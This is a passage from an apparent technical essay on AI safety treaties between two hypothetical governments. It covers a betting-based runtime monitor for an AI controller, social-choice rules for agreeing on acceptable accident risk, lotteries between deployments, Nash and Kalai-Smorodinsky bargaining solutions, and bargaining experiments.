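The monitor works like a gambler who bets on slips with imaginary money. It starts with 1 unit and stakes part of its wealth before each step. If it always stakes half, a slip multiplies its wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. When the probability of a slip is 1/4, these multipliers average exactly 1, so the monitor can't expect to gain. If the probability were 1/2, its wealth would typically pass 100 after about 50 steps. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm when its wealth reaches 100. By Ville's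 inequality, the probability of this ever happening while the certificate is valid is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

Giacobbe and colleagues' guarantee covers only the rate of false alarms. Their monitor detected real violations on benchmarks, but they have no general bound on how many it will miss. It suits faults that show up gradually over many steps, like the slippery hill. But if H is real, an accident under W has a 4% chance each year, and the first sign of trouble would probably be the accident itself. A monitor also tracks only the quantities in the certificate, so it could miss a harmful side effect that leaves them unchanged.

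With separate certificates, A and B could each run their own monitor. If the robot's slips set off A's alarm but not B's, the governments would have evidence from the real system about whose model was wrong. An alarm is useful only if something can take over. Ammann describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for how the three behave together. That certificate also depends on a world model, so the backup has to be simple enough to remain safe when the main controller's model turns out to be wrong.

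## Agreeing on how much risk is acceptable

A certificate for the limited deployment L can prove that the probability of a serious accident is at most 0.30%, but not that 0.30% is low enough. Governments A and B have so far shared a limit of 1%, but they could disagree about it as easily as they disagree about the hazard H. If A still wants 1% and B wants 0.2%, they have to negotiate the safety specification itself.

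Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose that stakeholders agree on binding limits before developers build a system. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments. They follow an AI system from the decision to build it to its behaviour in use, and match each stage with a known problem in social choice theory. They also treat the finished system as a kind of voting rule that takes a request and the stakeholders' stated preferences and returns an outcome. Auditors can then use conditions on fair voting to test the system. For example, they can run it with and without the stakeholders' input and check whether everyone prefers the result produced without that input, which would mean the input made things worse.

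They suggest using medians to set numerical limits, and voting rules that pick several winners to choose what to measure. They know of no method that does both together. A and B might need one, because B could accept a looser limit on accidents if the treaty also limited something else B cares about.

### One limit from two demands

The simplest rule requires a policy to meet every party's demand, so the strictest limit applies and adding a party can never loosen it. Under B's limit of 0.2%, neither deployment passes. L reaches 0.30% at B's highest value of p, the probability that H is real, and 0.22% even at B's lowest.

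Combining the lowest limit with merged beliefs can produce a test that is stricter than either government wants. If the demands were reversed, A would want a limit of 0.2% and B would want 1%. A puts L's accident probability at 0.16% or less and B puts it at 0.30% or less, so L would meet each government's limit by that government's own estimate. But L's accident probability reaches 0.30% on the merged range for p, so L would fail the merged test, which applies A's limit to B's more pessimistic estimate. Testing L against each government's limit with that government's own model avoids this.

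The risks allowed for different harms can add up. If A limits the probability of a long blackout to 1% and B limits the probability of injuries to 1%, the probability that at least one of them happens can still reach 2%. A system can often satisfy a list of prohibitions by doing nothing, but if A requires it to keep a region supplied and B forbids the only way of doing so, no policy satisfies both.

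A median works well for three governments. If their maximum acceptable risks are 0.2%, 1% and 2%, the median is 1%, and it stays there even if the strictest government lowers its limit to 0.001%. However, the government that wanted 0.2% must accept five times that risk.

With only two governments, there is no middle demand to choose. They can take the lower number, which is B's demand, or the higher one, which is A's. They can also take the midpoint, 0.6%, but either government can move it by exaggerating. Adding a third number as a reference, fixed in advance and perhaps taken from another dangerous industry, would give them a median. With a reference of 0.5%, the median is 0.5%, and neither government can pull it towards its own demand by exaggerating. But A and B would first have to agree on the reference.

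With approval voting, each party marks every limit it could accept. Suppose B marks everything up to 0.2%, and A marks 0.3% to 1%, because a tighter limit would rule out even L. No limit gets both votes. With two voters, approval voting finds a limit both accept if one exists and otherwise ends in a tie.

| Rule, if A wants 1% and B wants 0.2% | Joint limit | Deployments allowed on the merged range |
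|---|---|---|
| Strictest limit | 0.2% | None |
| Median with a reference of 0.5% | 0.5% | L |
| Midpoint | 0.6% | L |
| Higher of the two | 1% | L |
| Approval voting, both votes needed | None | None |

A single number also treats every serious accident alike. ARIA's 2024 call mentions societal risk curves, which regulators of nuclear power and aviation use to relate how often accidents happen to how many people they kill. A curve gives two governments more to bargain over. Government A could accept a tighter limit on accidents that kill a thousand people in return for a looser limit on accidents that kill ten.

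### Voting on the deployments themselves

The governments could also vote on which deployments to tolerate. Brill's social-choice project for ARIA funded a study of this question, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026). In it, each voter assigns a utility to every option and states which options she accepts. A rule then selects the options society consents to, which may be all of them or none.

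They give three reasons for refusing consent to an option: too few voters accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. The natural rule for deciding whether enough voters accept an option is to require a fixed share of approvals. They prove that this is the only kind of rule that judges each option without regard to the others, treats voters equally, treats options with equal utilities equally, and never drops an option because it gained an approval.

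To protect minorities, they adapt a rule by the economist Hervé Moulin and call it the *disapproval veto core*. A coalition can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and

coalition's share of the voters > 1 − share of the options that every member prefers to it.

A fifth of the voters can therefore block an option if they all reject it and all prefer more than four fifths of the menu to it. The rule is also transparent, because anyone can identify the coalition behind each exclusion. Dong and colleagues prove that any rule with this kind of transparency must exclude at least as much if it meets four conditions, including protecting a united minority in a polarised electorate.

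But this rule can permit options that hardly anyone supports. The *approval-weighted veto core* corrects this by dividing the coalition's size by the number of voters who approve the option, instead of by all voters. An option then needs approval from at least half the voters, and small minorities keep roughly proportional power. Dong and colleagues add a rule based on pairwise comparisons to exclude options when a clearly better one exists. The combined rule meets all three principles, and whenever some options have unanimous approval, it permits only options that all voters approve.

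The tests used synthetic votes and survey data on political elections, AI answers to ethical questions, kidney allocation and driving dilemmas. Simple majority approval accepted options that the disapproval veto core would have blocked in 50 of 319 votes on AI answers and 37 of 60 on kidney allocation. The disapproval veto core accepted options without majority support in all nine political elections. The approval-weighted version made neither mistake in any vote. These results assume that voters answer truthfully and concern groups of individuals, so how the rules apply to two governments has to be worked out from their definitions.

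Suppose A approves both deployments and prefers the wide one, W, while B accepts only the other, L. A 50% approval rule permits W, since A is half of the voters. The disapproval veto core also fails to stop W, because B would have to prefer more than half of the options to W, and B prefers only one of the two. The approval-weighted version lets B block W, which leaves L, the option both accept.

If B tightens its limit to 0.2%, it rejects L too, but the approval-weighted rule still permits L. When one of two governments approves an option, the other can block it only if it prefers something else on the menu, and B prefers L to the only other option. If "no deployment" were added as a third option, B could prefer it to L and block L. Whoever writes the menu therefore has some control over what one government can veto.

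### Turning several goals into one score

A specification can require the system to achieve a goal as well as avoid harm, such as restoring power to a region without injuring anyone. Engineers call this a *reach-avoid* specification. ARIA's call suggested combining such specifications into one score.

Suppose W restores power with probability 90% and L with probability 50%. The governments give one point for success and deduct 20 points for a serious accident. At p = 0.50, B's highest value, W scores 0.90 − 20 × 0.0205 = 0.49 on average, and L scores 0.50 − 20 × 0.003 = 0.44. W scores higher even though its accident probability is about twice the treaty's 1% limit. L scores higher only if the deduction is above about 23 points.

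Two governments that disagreed about the limit would probably also disagree about the deduction, and the score makes that disagreement harder to see. With a weighted score, a large enough benefit can also outweigh any accident probability. To keep a hard limit, the governments would have to apply it separately and use the score only to rank the policies that meet it.

### A lottery that everyone accepts

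With a hard limit, choosing the policy at random can help. Go back to the shared limit of 1%, and let q be the probability that a lottery picks W instead of L. At B's highest p, the overall accident probability is

0.0205q + 0.003(1 − q) = 0.003 + 0.0175q,

which is at most 1% if q is at most 0.40. B can accept a 40% chance of W even though it rejects W itself. A puts the accident probability of the same lottery at 0.37% or less. If B demands 0.2%, no lottery works, because L alone already reaches 0.30%.

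Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study how to find such a lottery when the parties keep their values and limits private. Each party has a value between 0 and 1 for every option and a minimum that it will accept, and it accepts a lottery if the expected value reaches that minimum. For B, the value of a deployment could be the probability of no accident, with a minimum of 0.99. The algorithm can only show a party a lottery and ask for a yes or no. In outline, it works as follows:

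1. It picks a lottery that satisfies every boundary found so far.
2. It asks the remaining parties in turn. If they all say yes, it returns the lottery.
3. If a party says no, it finds that party's boundary. It asks about each option alone, and then about mixtures of an option the party accepts and one it rejects, halving the gap each time.
4. It returns to step 1. If a party rejects every option, or no lottery satisfies all the boundaries, it reports that no acceptable lottery exists.

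B would reject a 50% chance of W (1.18%), accept 25% (0.74%), accept 37.5% (0.96%) and reject 43.75% (1.07%), so the answers converge on 40%. The method has to assume that values and limits are rounded, because Choo and colleagues prove that without rounding, no finite number of questions is always enough. If B's numbers are multiples of 0.05 percentage points, halving the range 23 times identifies 40% exactly.

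B never reveals its beliefs or its limit separately. Its boundary would be the same if its highest p were 0.30 and its limit were 0.64%. This suits governments that want to protect intelligence assessments, but it also means nobody learns whether B's objection is about facts or values.

The number of questions grows at most in proportion to n² + nm log(1/ε), where n is the number of parties, m the number of options and ε the rounding unit. A randomised version needs fewer questions on average when there are many parties and few options. Any method must ask a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to the number of parties. Advisers can reduce the number of questions by guessing which parties will be hardest to satisfy or which lottery will work, and a bad guess never makes the answer wrong.

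In one of the paper's examples, three parties each reject at least one of three options, and no option satisfies all of them, but a lottery over the options with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15% does. In another, two parties each insist on at least a 60% chance of their favourite option, which is impossible because the chances would add up to 120%. A's and B's demands would also be incompatible if A refused to join without at least a 50% chance of W.

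When no lottery over m options is acceptable to every party, a group of at most m parties is enough to prove it. Fifty governments choosing between W and L could therefore trace any deadlock to one or two of them. Choo and colleagues conclude that the parties should then change the options instead of searching longer. If B demands an accident risk of at most 0.2%, engineers could redesign L so that its accident probability when H is real falls from 0.5% to 0.3%. Evidence that lowered B's highest p to 0.25 would also be enough. The parties could instead settle for a lottery that satisfies as many of them as possible, but finding one is NP-hard even when everyone's values are known.

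Unanimity may also leave a range of answers. If A needs at least a 25% chance of W, everything from 25% to 40% is acceptable to both. The algorithm chooses by giving as much probability as possible to the first option on its list, so it returns 40% if the list starts with W and 25% if it starts with L. The governments would want a better reason for their choice than the order of a list, and bargaining rules such as the Nash solution are meant to provide one.

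The method can also fail for a party that judges each lottery by the worst distribution in a credal set. Suppose p could be anything from 0 to 1. One deployment has a 2% accident probability if H is real and none otherwise, and another has a 2% probability if H is not real and none otherwise. Each reaches 2% in its worst case, but an even lottery between them gives exactly 1% whatever p is. A government with a 1% limit would reject both deployments and accept the lottery. The algorithm would stop after the two rejections and wrongly report that no acceptable lottery exists. This doesn't happen with W and L, because p = 0.50 is B's worst case for both.

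### After the draw

The 40% lottery meets B's limit only until the draw. If the draw selects W, B faces an accident probability of up to 2.05% by its own estimate, and the draw gives B no reason to lower that estimate. If the treaty requires a certificate for whichever policy is running, W fails as soon as it is deployed. Choo and colleagues' theorems don't cover this problem, because they assess acceptability in expectation and leave out strategic behaviour.

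One answer is to replace a single draw with many small ones. Choo and colleagues give the example of sending 90% of traffic to a strong but risky model and 10% to a safer fallback. If the governments could divide the deployment among 100 similar districts, they could run W in 40 and L in 60, and B's upper probability would be 1% with no lottery. If they instead drew separately for each district with a 40% chance of W, the number of W districts would usually be between 30 and 50, and B's upper probability would be between about 0.8% and 1.2%. Lowering the chance to 30% would leave only about a 1% probability of having more than 40 W districts.

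This works only if the danger shrinks in proportion to the deployment. H is either real in every district or in none, so splitting the deployment evens out the randomness of the draw but leaves the uncertainty about H. W might also be dangerous because it is wide. If the hazard appears only when one system controls the whole grid, running W in 40 districts is a different policy, and the engineers' 4% figure is weak evidence about its risk.

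Another answer is to hold B to its commitment. B knew before signing that the draw might select W, and accepted that chance because the draw might also select L. On this view, the treaty's limit applies to the whole arrangement, and B can demand a certificate only for the lottery. Public randomness would prevent rigging, but it wouldn't stop B from withdrawing if W wins, or A from asking for a new draw if L wins. The larger the possible accident, the more B would gain by withdrawing. A treaty would have to state when the limit applies, and before the draw, B would need to give up some of its ability to stop W.

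A cap on each outcome protects B without relying so heavily on its promise. The treaty could require each party's upper probability of an accident to be at most 1% for the lottery as a whole and at most 1.5% for every deployment in it. This would rule out W. Suppose engineers designed a medium deployment with an accident probability of 2.7% if H is real and 0.1% if it is not. B's upper probability for it would be 1.4%, so a lottery could choose it up to about 63% of the time and L otherwise. A cap of 1% would remove the problem completely, but it would leave only L.

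## Choosing a policy by a bargaining solution

Both governments may accept several lotteries between the wide deployment W and the limited deployment L, but A wants the highest chance of W and B wants the lowest. To choose one lottery, they need a bargaining solution, a rule that selects an agreement based on what each party would get under every possible agreement and without one. Economists have proposed several solutions that give different answers, and the best-known ones favour a party that can do well without a deal.

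### What the deployments are worth

Suppose both governments value L at 20, W at 48 and a serious accident at −2,000, and that no deal is worth 0 to either. They still disagree about p, the probability that the hazard H is real, and each judges a deployment by the worst case in its own credal set. A therefore uses p = 0.15 and B uses p = 0.50. For A, W is worth 48 − 2,000 × 0.00685 = 34.3. The other figures follow in the same way:

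| | L | W |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to A | 16.8 | 34.3 |
| Worth to B | 14 | 7 |

Both governments prefer either deployment to no deal, but A prefers W and B prefers L. A lottery that picks W with probability q and L otherwise is worth 16.8 + 17.5q to A and 14 − 7q to B. Increasing q by 0.1 raises its value to A by 1.75 and lowers its value to B by 0.7.

### Nash's solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave the theory its standard form. Nash assumed that two people are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Each has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome and values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers. The *feasible set* contains every pair of utilities that some agreement would produce. It is convex because the two can agree to a lottery. The *disagreement point* is the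 pair of utilities they get if they make no deal.

Nash then listed conditions that a reasonable rule should meet:

- **Pareto optimality.** No other feasible outcome is better for both parties.
- **Symmetry.** If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the parties would choose an outcome from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
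- **Scale invariance.** Changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility does not change the agreement. Nash built this into his definition of utility, and later authors list it separately.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains,

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where u is a party's utility from the agreement and d is its utility at the disagreement point.

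In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5. This trade is the solution because the product of the gains, 60, is the largest possible, even though the gains are unequal.

For A and B, the Nash product is (16.8 + 17.5q)(14 − 7q), which is largest at q = 0.52, where A gets 25.9 and B gets 10.4. The product rises with q up to that point, so if the treaty's 1% limit caps q at 0.40, the Nash solution is q = 0.40, which gives A 23.8 and B 11.2.

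Nash's proof that no other rule meets the conditions is short:

1. Divide each party's gains by its gain at the point with the largest product. That point becomes (1, 1).
2. No feasible pair of gains now adds up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small chance, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product above 1.
3. Draw a large square that contains the whole feasible set, treats the parties symmetrically and has one side on the line where the gains add up to 2. If every point in the square were feasible, Pareto optimality and symmetry would leave only (1, 1).
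4. Remove the points that are not really feasible. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the parties still choose (1, 1). Scale invariance then lets them return to the original units.

In the example, the rescaled gains run from (0.65, 1.35) at L to (1.32, 0.68) at W, and the lottery with q = 0.52 lies at (1, 1).

### Other rules

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced one of Nash's conditions and got a different solution. It gives each party the same fraction of its maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A party's maximum gain is the most it could gain without making the other worse off than under no deal, which is 34.3 for A and 14 for B. At q = 0.505, each gets about 75% of its maximum gain.

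The *egalitarian* solution makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. It picks L, where the smaller gain is B's 14, because giving W any probability would reduce that gain. A *utilitarian* rule maximises the total gain, which is 41.3 for W and 30.8 for L, so it picks W.

| Rule | Chance of W | If B's figures are tripled | If the 1% limit restricts the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
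| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Egalitarian | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

The middle column shows why the Nash solution needs no comparison of utilities between parties. Tripling all of B's figures triples every product, so the same lottery still has the largest one. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules compare A's numbers directly with B's, so a change of units changes their answer. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes this as a split at the core of the theory. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers with no meaning outside one party's choices, while the egalitarian and utilitarian rules treat them as something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

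This is convenient for rival governments because they do not have to agree on how much a loss in one country matters compared with a gain in the other. But the Nash solution therefore does not account for the size of the stakes. If every consequence for B, good or bad, were ten times as large, the lottery would still give W a 52% chance.

Rescaling each party's utilities to the same spread and then maximising the sum can leave one party worse off than with no compromise, which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions never do. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a study of cooperation between agents who can never communicate, gives a two-player example of such a loss.

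The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky figures for A and B are almost the same, but they can diverge when the options change. If the treaty's limit were 1.5%, q could be as high as 0.69. The Nash solution would stay at 0.52, because that lottery is still available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would fall to 0.38, even though its earlier choice is also still allowed, because the limit lowers the best outcome A could get. At a 1% limit, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 0.24 if the governments treat the limit as part of the bargaining problem, and 0.40 if they choose a lottery first and then reduce q to meet the limit. They would have to specify the procedure in advance.

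This sensitivity has an advantage for B. Suppose engineers make W slightly safer, so that its accident probability if H is real falls from 4% to 3.6%. The new version is worth 46.5 before allowing for accidents, and 34 to A and 9.5 to B after allowing for them. The Nash solution now selects it outright, and B's utility falls from 10.4 to 9.5. B, the more cautious government, would therefore have had a reason to oppose the safety research. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B's utility rises from 10.5 to 11.2. I think this is the best argument for using that rule in a safety treaty, although a 1% limit would also remove the problem, because both governments would then gain from the new version under the Nash solution.

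Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, partly because of how it treats parties with the same goals. If two of three players share a utility function, the Nash solution gives their shared goal two thirds of the gains from cooperation, which he considers fairer than the half it gets under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In a treaty, though, this would reward a government for recruiting others that share its goals. If a third government with A's beliefs and values joined, the uncapped Nash solution would pick W with certainty. If it had B's instead, the chance of W would fall to 0.03. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the chance would stay at 0.51 in both cases.

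An asymmetric version of the Nash solution raises each party's gain to an agreed power, so that a bloc's weight need not grow with its membership, but the governments would have to negotiate those powers. Treutlein also shows that with three or more parties, some can sometimes do better by leaving the deal and making their own.

### Alternating offers

A government might ask why it should accept a result just because it follows from a list of conditions. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), a RAND Corporation paper, describes a second way to derive a solution, which is to model the negotiation itself as a game. The best-known model of this kind is Ariel Rubinstein's, from 1982, in which the parties take turns making offers that the other side accepts or refuses. In one version, the talks may break down for good after each refusal.

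If the probability of a breakdown is 10%, B should accept any lottery worth at least 90% of what B could secure with its own offer in the next round, and A should apply the same rule to B's offers. These two conditions imply that A would open with q = 0.60 and B would open with 0.44, and in either case the other party would accept at once. If the probability of a breakdown is 1%, the opening offers are 0.53 and 0.51. As the probability approaches zero, both offers converge on the Nash solution of 0.52.

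In the version where the parties lose by delaying agreement, the more impatient party gets less. A government that fears falling behind in an AI race would therefore get less, even if its estimate of the hazard were correct. People do not follow the model exactly. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the results, and that players tended to refuse unfair offers.

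### Fallbacks and threats

So far the disagreement point has been 0 for both parties. Suppose A develops a weaker system of its own, which would be worth 10 to it if the talks failed. The Nash product becomes (6.8 + 17.5q)(14 − 7q), and the chance of W rises from 0.52 to 0.81. A's utility rises from 25.9 to 30.9 and B's falls from 10.4 to 8.4, although W, L and H are the same as before. If instead B had a fallback worth 5 and A's were still 0, the chance of W would fall to 0.16.

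Each government therefore has a reason to build its own system before the talks begin, which may be the race the treaty is meant to prevent. The 1% limit reduces A's advantage, because the lottery stays at 0.40 no matter how good A's fallback becomes. But if A could get more than 23.8 on its own, it would have no reason to sign.

Nash's 1950 theory covers only cases where neither person can affect the other without consent. Powerful AI systems fall outside it, since an accident in one country could harm its neighbours. Nash (1953), the published version of his RAND paper, extended the theory to threats. Each party first declares what it will do if the talks fail. These declarations fix the disagreement point, from which the parties reach the Nash solution. Each party therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the final deal.

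Say A threatens to cut off a supply of chips if there is no deal, which would lower A's fallback by 2 and B's by 4. The chance of W rises to 0.75, and A ends up with 29.9, which is 4 more than before, without having to carry out the threat. In this example, each point the threat takes off B's fallback adds 1.25 to A's result, and each point it takes off A's own fallback reduces that result by 0.5. This is because every point B gives up in the lottery is worth 2.5 points to A. A can therefore gain from a threat that would hurt A more than B, as long as it would hurt A less than 2.5 times as much. B gains only from threats that would hurt A more than 2.5 times as much as B.

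A could also threaten to deploy W without B's agreement. If B would then get none of the benefits and an accident would cost it 1,000, B's fallback would be −20.5 by its own worst estimate. If sanctions would cancel A's gains and leave A's fallback at 0, the uncapped Nash solution would give A the wide deployment outright. B would also have a reason to give up the 1% limit, since it values W at 7, which is much better than −20.5. A safety limit survives this kind of threat only if B would refuse to trade it away.

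A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the party making it. If the talks failed, A would do better to keep selling the chips, and B knows this. Nash's theory therefore needs some way to bind parties to their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, argue that enforcement is much less of a problem in a relationship without a fixed end, where the parties can also sign contracts. Governments usually have such relationships, so their threats may be more believable than a single round of bargaining suggests. Treutlein notes that bargaining from threats can also produce outcomes worse than the equilibrium the parties would reach if each pursued its own interests.

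Payments between the governments would change the result. Nash showed that if both sides value a common currency in the same way, they should choose the policy with the largest total gain and then use money to equalise their gains. Here they would deploy W, for a total of 41.3, and A would pay B 13.65 so that each ends up with 20.65. Only the difference between the two fallbacks matters in such a bargain, so each side would choose its threat to shift that difference in its own favour. *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, by Kalai and Kalai, finds that all the major theories of bargaining with threats agree when two fully informed parties can make such transfers. But even a payment that satisfies B does not lower the accident probability, and by B's estimate W still breaks the 1% limit.

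### Finding the frontier

With two deployments, a person can work out the Pareto frontier by hand. But an AI system that runs a power grid could follow an enormous number of policies, and the solver would need a way to identify the ones worth considering. ARIA's 2024 funding call suggested *multi-objective reinforcement learning* for this. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one reward signal, while the multi-objective kind uses a separate signal for each party, so every policy has one score per party. ARIA was interested in the *offline* form, which learns from recorded data instead of by trying actions.

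For two parties, one simple method works as follows:

1. Train a policy for A's score alone and another for B's score alone.
2. Find the weights that make the two policies equally good in a weighted sum of the scores.
3. Train a new policy to maximise that weighted sum.
4. If the new policy beats both, add it to the frontier and repeat the procedure between each pair of neighbours. If it doesn't, that stretch of the frontier is complete.

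In the example, the first step gives deployments W and L, which both have a weighted score of 51.8 if B's score counts 2.5 times as much as A's. Suppose the engineers' medium deployment, which has an accident probability of 2.7% if H is real, is worth 40 before accidents. It would be worth 30.2 to A and 12 to B, for a weighted score of 60.2, so step 3 should find it. The uncapped Nash solution then selects it outright, and both governments do better than under the lottery between W and L, which gave them 25.9 and 10.4. Switching from the Nash solution to another bargaining rule, by contrast, only helps one government at the other's expense.

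Training may miss the best policy for a given set of weights, so failing to find an improvement does not prove that none exists. Maximizing a weighted sum returns W or L and gives no reason to prefer a lottery between them, so the solver has to calculate the lottery's probabilities afterwards. A and B each use the worst case from their own credal set, so training has to search for two worst cases at once, one in each government's model.

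The weights also matter if the governments run separate systems instead of one. Treutlein proves that, when each party's benefits add up and the frontiers are smooth, the parties reach a Pareto-optimal result only if they all maximise the same weighted sum. If two governments each trained a fair system but used different weights, both would miss gains they could have shared.

### Bargaining when beliefs are disputed

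The calculations above keep A's and B's credal sets separate. If the governments first adopt the hull merge, both have to plan for p = 0.50. L is then worth 14 to each of them and W is worth 7, so both prefer L and the merge settles the dispute in B's favour before the solver runs. B gets its first choice without conceding anything, while A gets 16.8 by its own estimate, compared with 25.9 under the uncapped Nash solution.

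A different merge can lead to a different preference. If the governments average their sets with equal weights, the highest p is 0.325, and W is worth 20.65 to each, compared with 15.4 for L. Both would then prefer W, as they would for any highest p below 0.40, although the 1% limit would still forbid it. One merging method gives B everything and another gives A almost everything, even if A and B see the choice between methods as purely statistical.

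When the sets are kept apart, a party that judges by its worst case can value a lottery above the average value of its outcomes. This can happen with a lottery between two deployments that are dangerous under opposite conditions. Nash's argument still holds, because mixing can only add to what is feasible and the set of utilities remains convex. But the solver has to evaluate each lottery directly, not by averaging the values of its outcomes, and the parties have to agree to assess the worst case before the draw.

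Nash also assumed that each party knows the other's preferences. In 1972, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended his solution to parties who don't. The extended solution treats each *type*, meaning each set of preferences and information that a party might have, as a separate bargainer. It raises each type's gain to the power of that type's probability, then multiplies the results together.

Suppose A thinks B's highest value of p is equally likely to be 0.50 or 0.30. At 0.30, B values W at 22.6 and L at 15.6, so this milder B also wants the wide deployment. The treaty can guarantee W to the milder B and give the stricter B a lottery. The extended product is largest when that lottery gives W a 36% chance, compared with 52% when A knew that B was strict. A can concede more because it expects to get W anyway half of the time. Neither type would gain by posing as the other in this example,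 although lying can help in other cases.

Most work on incomplete information assumes that the parties started from the same prior, so that only private information can make them disagree. Treutlein also makes this assumption, and lists relaxing it as an important task for future work. The assumption fails if A and B have read the same reports and still disagree about H, and sharing private information would not resolve their disagreement.

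### What people do in the laboratory

A bargaining solution is easier to defend to a parliament if people find its results reasonable. Nydegger and Owen, in *Two-Person Bargaining*, tested Nash's conditions on 30 pairs of male students. Ten pairs had to divide a dollar, and all ten split it equally. Another ten had the same task, but one player could receive no more than 60 cents. All ten again split the dollar equally, as Nash's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives implies, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution predicts that the capped player gets 37.5 cents.

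The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. By scale invariance, this difference should not affect the split, so each player should get 30 chips. Instead, all ten pairs gave 20 chips to the player who earned 2 cents per chip and 40 to the other, which gave each player 40 cents. The students compared their gains with each other's, a comparison the Nash solution is designed to avoid.

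Knowing the other side's payoffs seems to affect the agreements people reach. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes the pair's earlier experiment, in which two players divided lottery tickets. Each player's tickets gave a chance of winning a personal prize, $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. The Nash solution predicts an equal split of the tickets, while equal expected money would require a gap of 50 percentage points in favour of the player with the smaller prize. The average gap was 34.6 points when both players knew both prizes, and close to zero when each knew only their own. The paper's new experiment found violations of scale invariance even with partial information, so withholding information about payoffs does not reliably lead people to the Nash solution.

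For the largest of these tests, reported in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) recruited 210 people in Paris and Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, which laid eggs that the players sold for real money. The twelve versions of the task differed in the number of eggs per hen, the taxes and what each player got if they failed to agree. About 86% of pairs reached a deal, and 99% of the deals used all the hens. Equal pay was the most common result, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions predicted the agreements poorly.

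*Deal-me-out* was the rule closest to the agreements on average. It divides the money equally unless that would leave someone with less than their fallback, the amount they would get without a deal. In that case, that person gets exactly the fallback and the other keeps the rest. However, in two of the twelve versions, more than half of the agreements gave one player less than their fallback. Equal division became rare only when it would have cost a player 62% or more of the fallback. Among pairs that failed to agree, 64% did so because the player with the worse fallback refused to take less than the other.

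*How fully do people exploit their bargaining position* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) describes a recurring puzzle in which people exploit a strong position less than theory predicts. In *What Price Compromise* (Bone, Hey and Suckling, 2006), pairs of players chose among three options, two that each favored one player and a compromise that Nash's conditions rule out. They often chose the compromise.

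Students dividing a few euros are weak evidence about governments, whose negotiators answer to others and may bargain for years. Still, if A and B could see each other's figures and behaved like these students, they would probably end up nearer to L, which is worth 16.8 and 14, than to a lottery worth 25.9 and 10.4. When A's fallback changes, a solver moves the chance of W from 0.52 to 0.81, and A and B would probably react less. A weaker government that hands the bargain to software could therefore lose some of the benefit of the restraint that human negotiators tend to show.

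## Agreement for conflicting reasons, and bets hidden in the deal

The last bargaining example gave different answers depending on whether the solver merged A's and B's beliefs before weighing their gains. That choice can matter even when both governments want the same thing, because no method that merges beliefs and values separately can always respect a shared wish. But the governments may want the same thing only because they disagree about the facts, and there may be good reason not to count that as agreement in a treaty.

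### Why separate merging fails

Suppose a group and its members agree on the probabilities and all maximise expected utility. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

This result fails when people disagree about probabilities. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979), Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed that a group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any probability all its members share and that its choices are always Pareto optimal. They proved that the group's probabilities must then be those of one member, a dictator. Philippe Mongin reached a similar result in 1995, using Leonard Savage's standard model of decisions under uncertainty.

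For example, suppose each government can protect its own territory against the hazard H with an upgrade that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 50 if H is real. The upgrade is worth buying if p, the probability that H is real, is above 0.20.

- A puts p at 0.15 or less, so it doesn't want the upgrade at home, and B doesn't care what A does there. If the group respects these preferences, its own p must be below 0.20.
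- B puts p at 0.30 or more, so it wants the upgrade at home, and A doesn't care. If the group respects these preferences, its p must be above 0.20.

Any single value of p therefore overrules one government on a matter that affects nobody else, unless the group ignores that government's values altogether. The hull merge doesn't help if the group plans for the worst case, which is p = 0.50. Going without an upgrade then loses 25 and buying one costs 10, so the group buys both, including the one that A rejects.

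A treaty could leave such upgrades to each government. But a policy for a shared system makes many choices at once. Some matter mostly to A and others mostly to B, and a verifier that uses one merged model applies the same p to all of them.

### Two gentlemen and a duel

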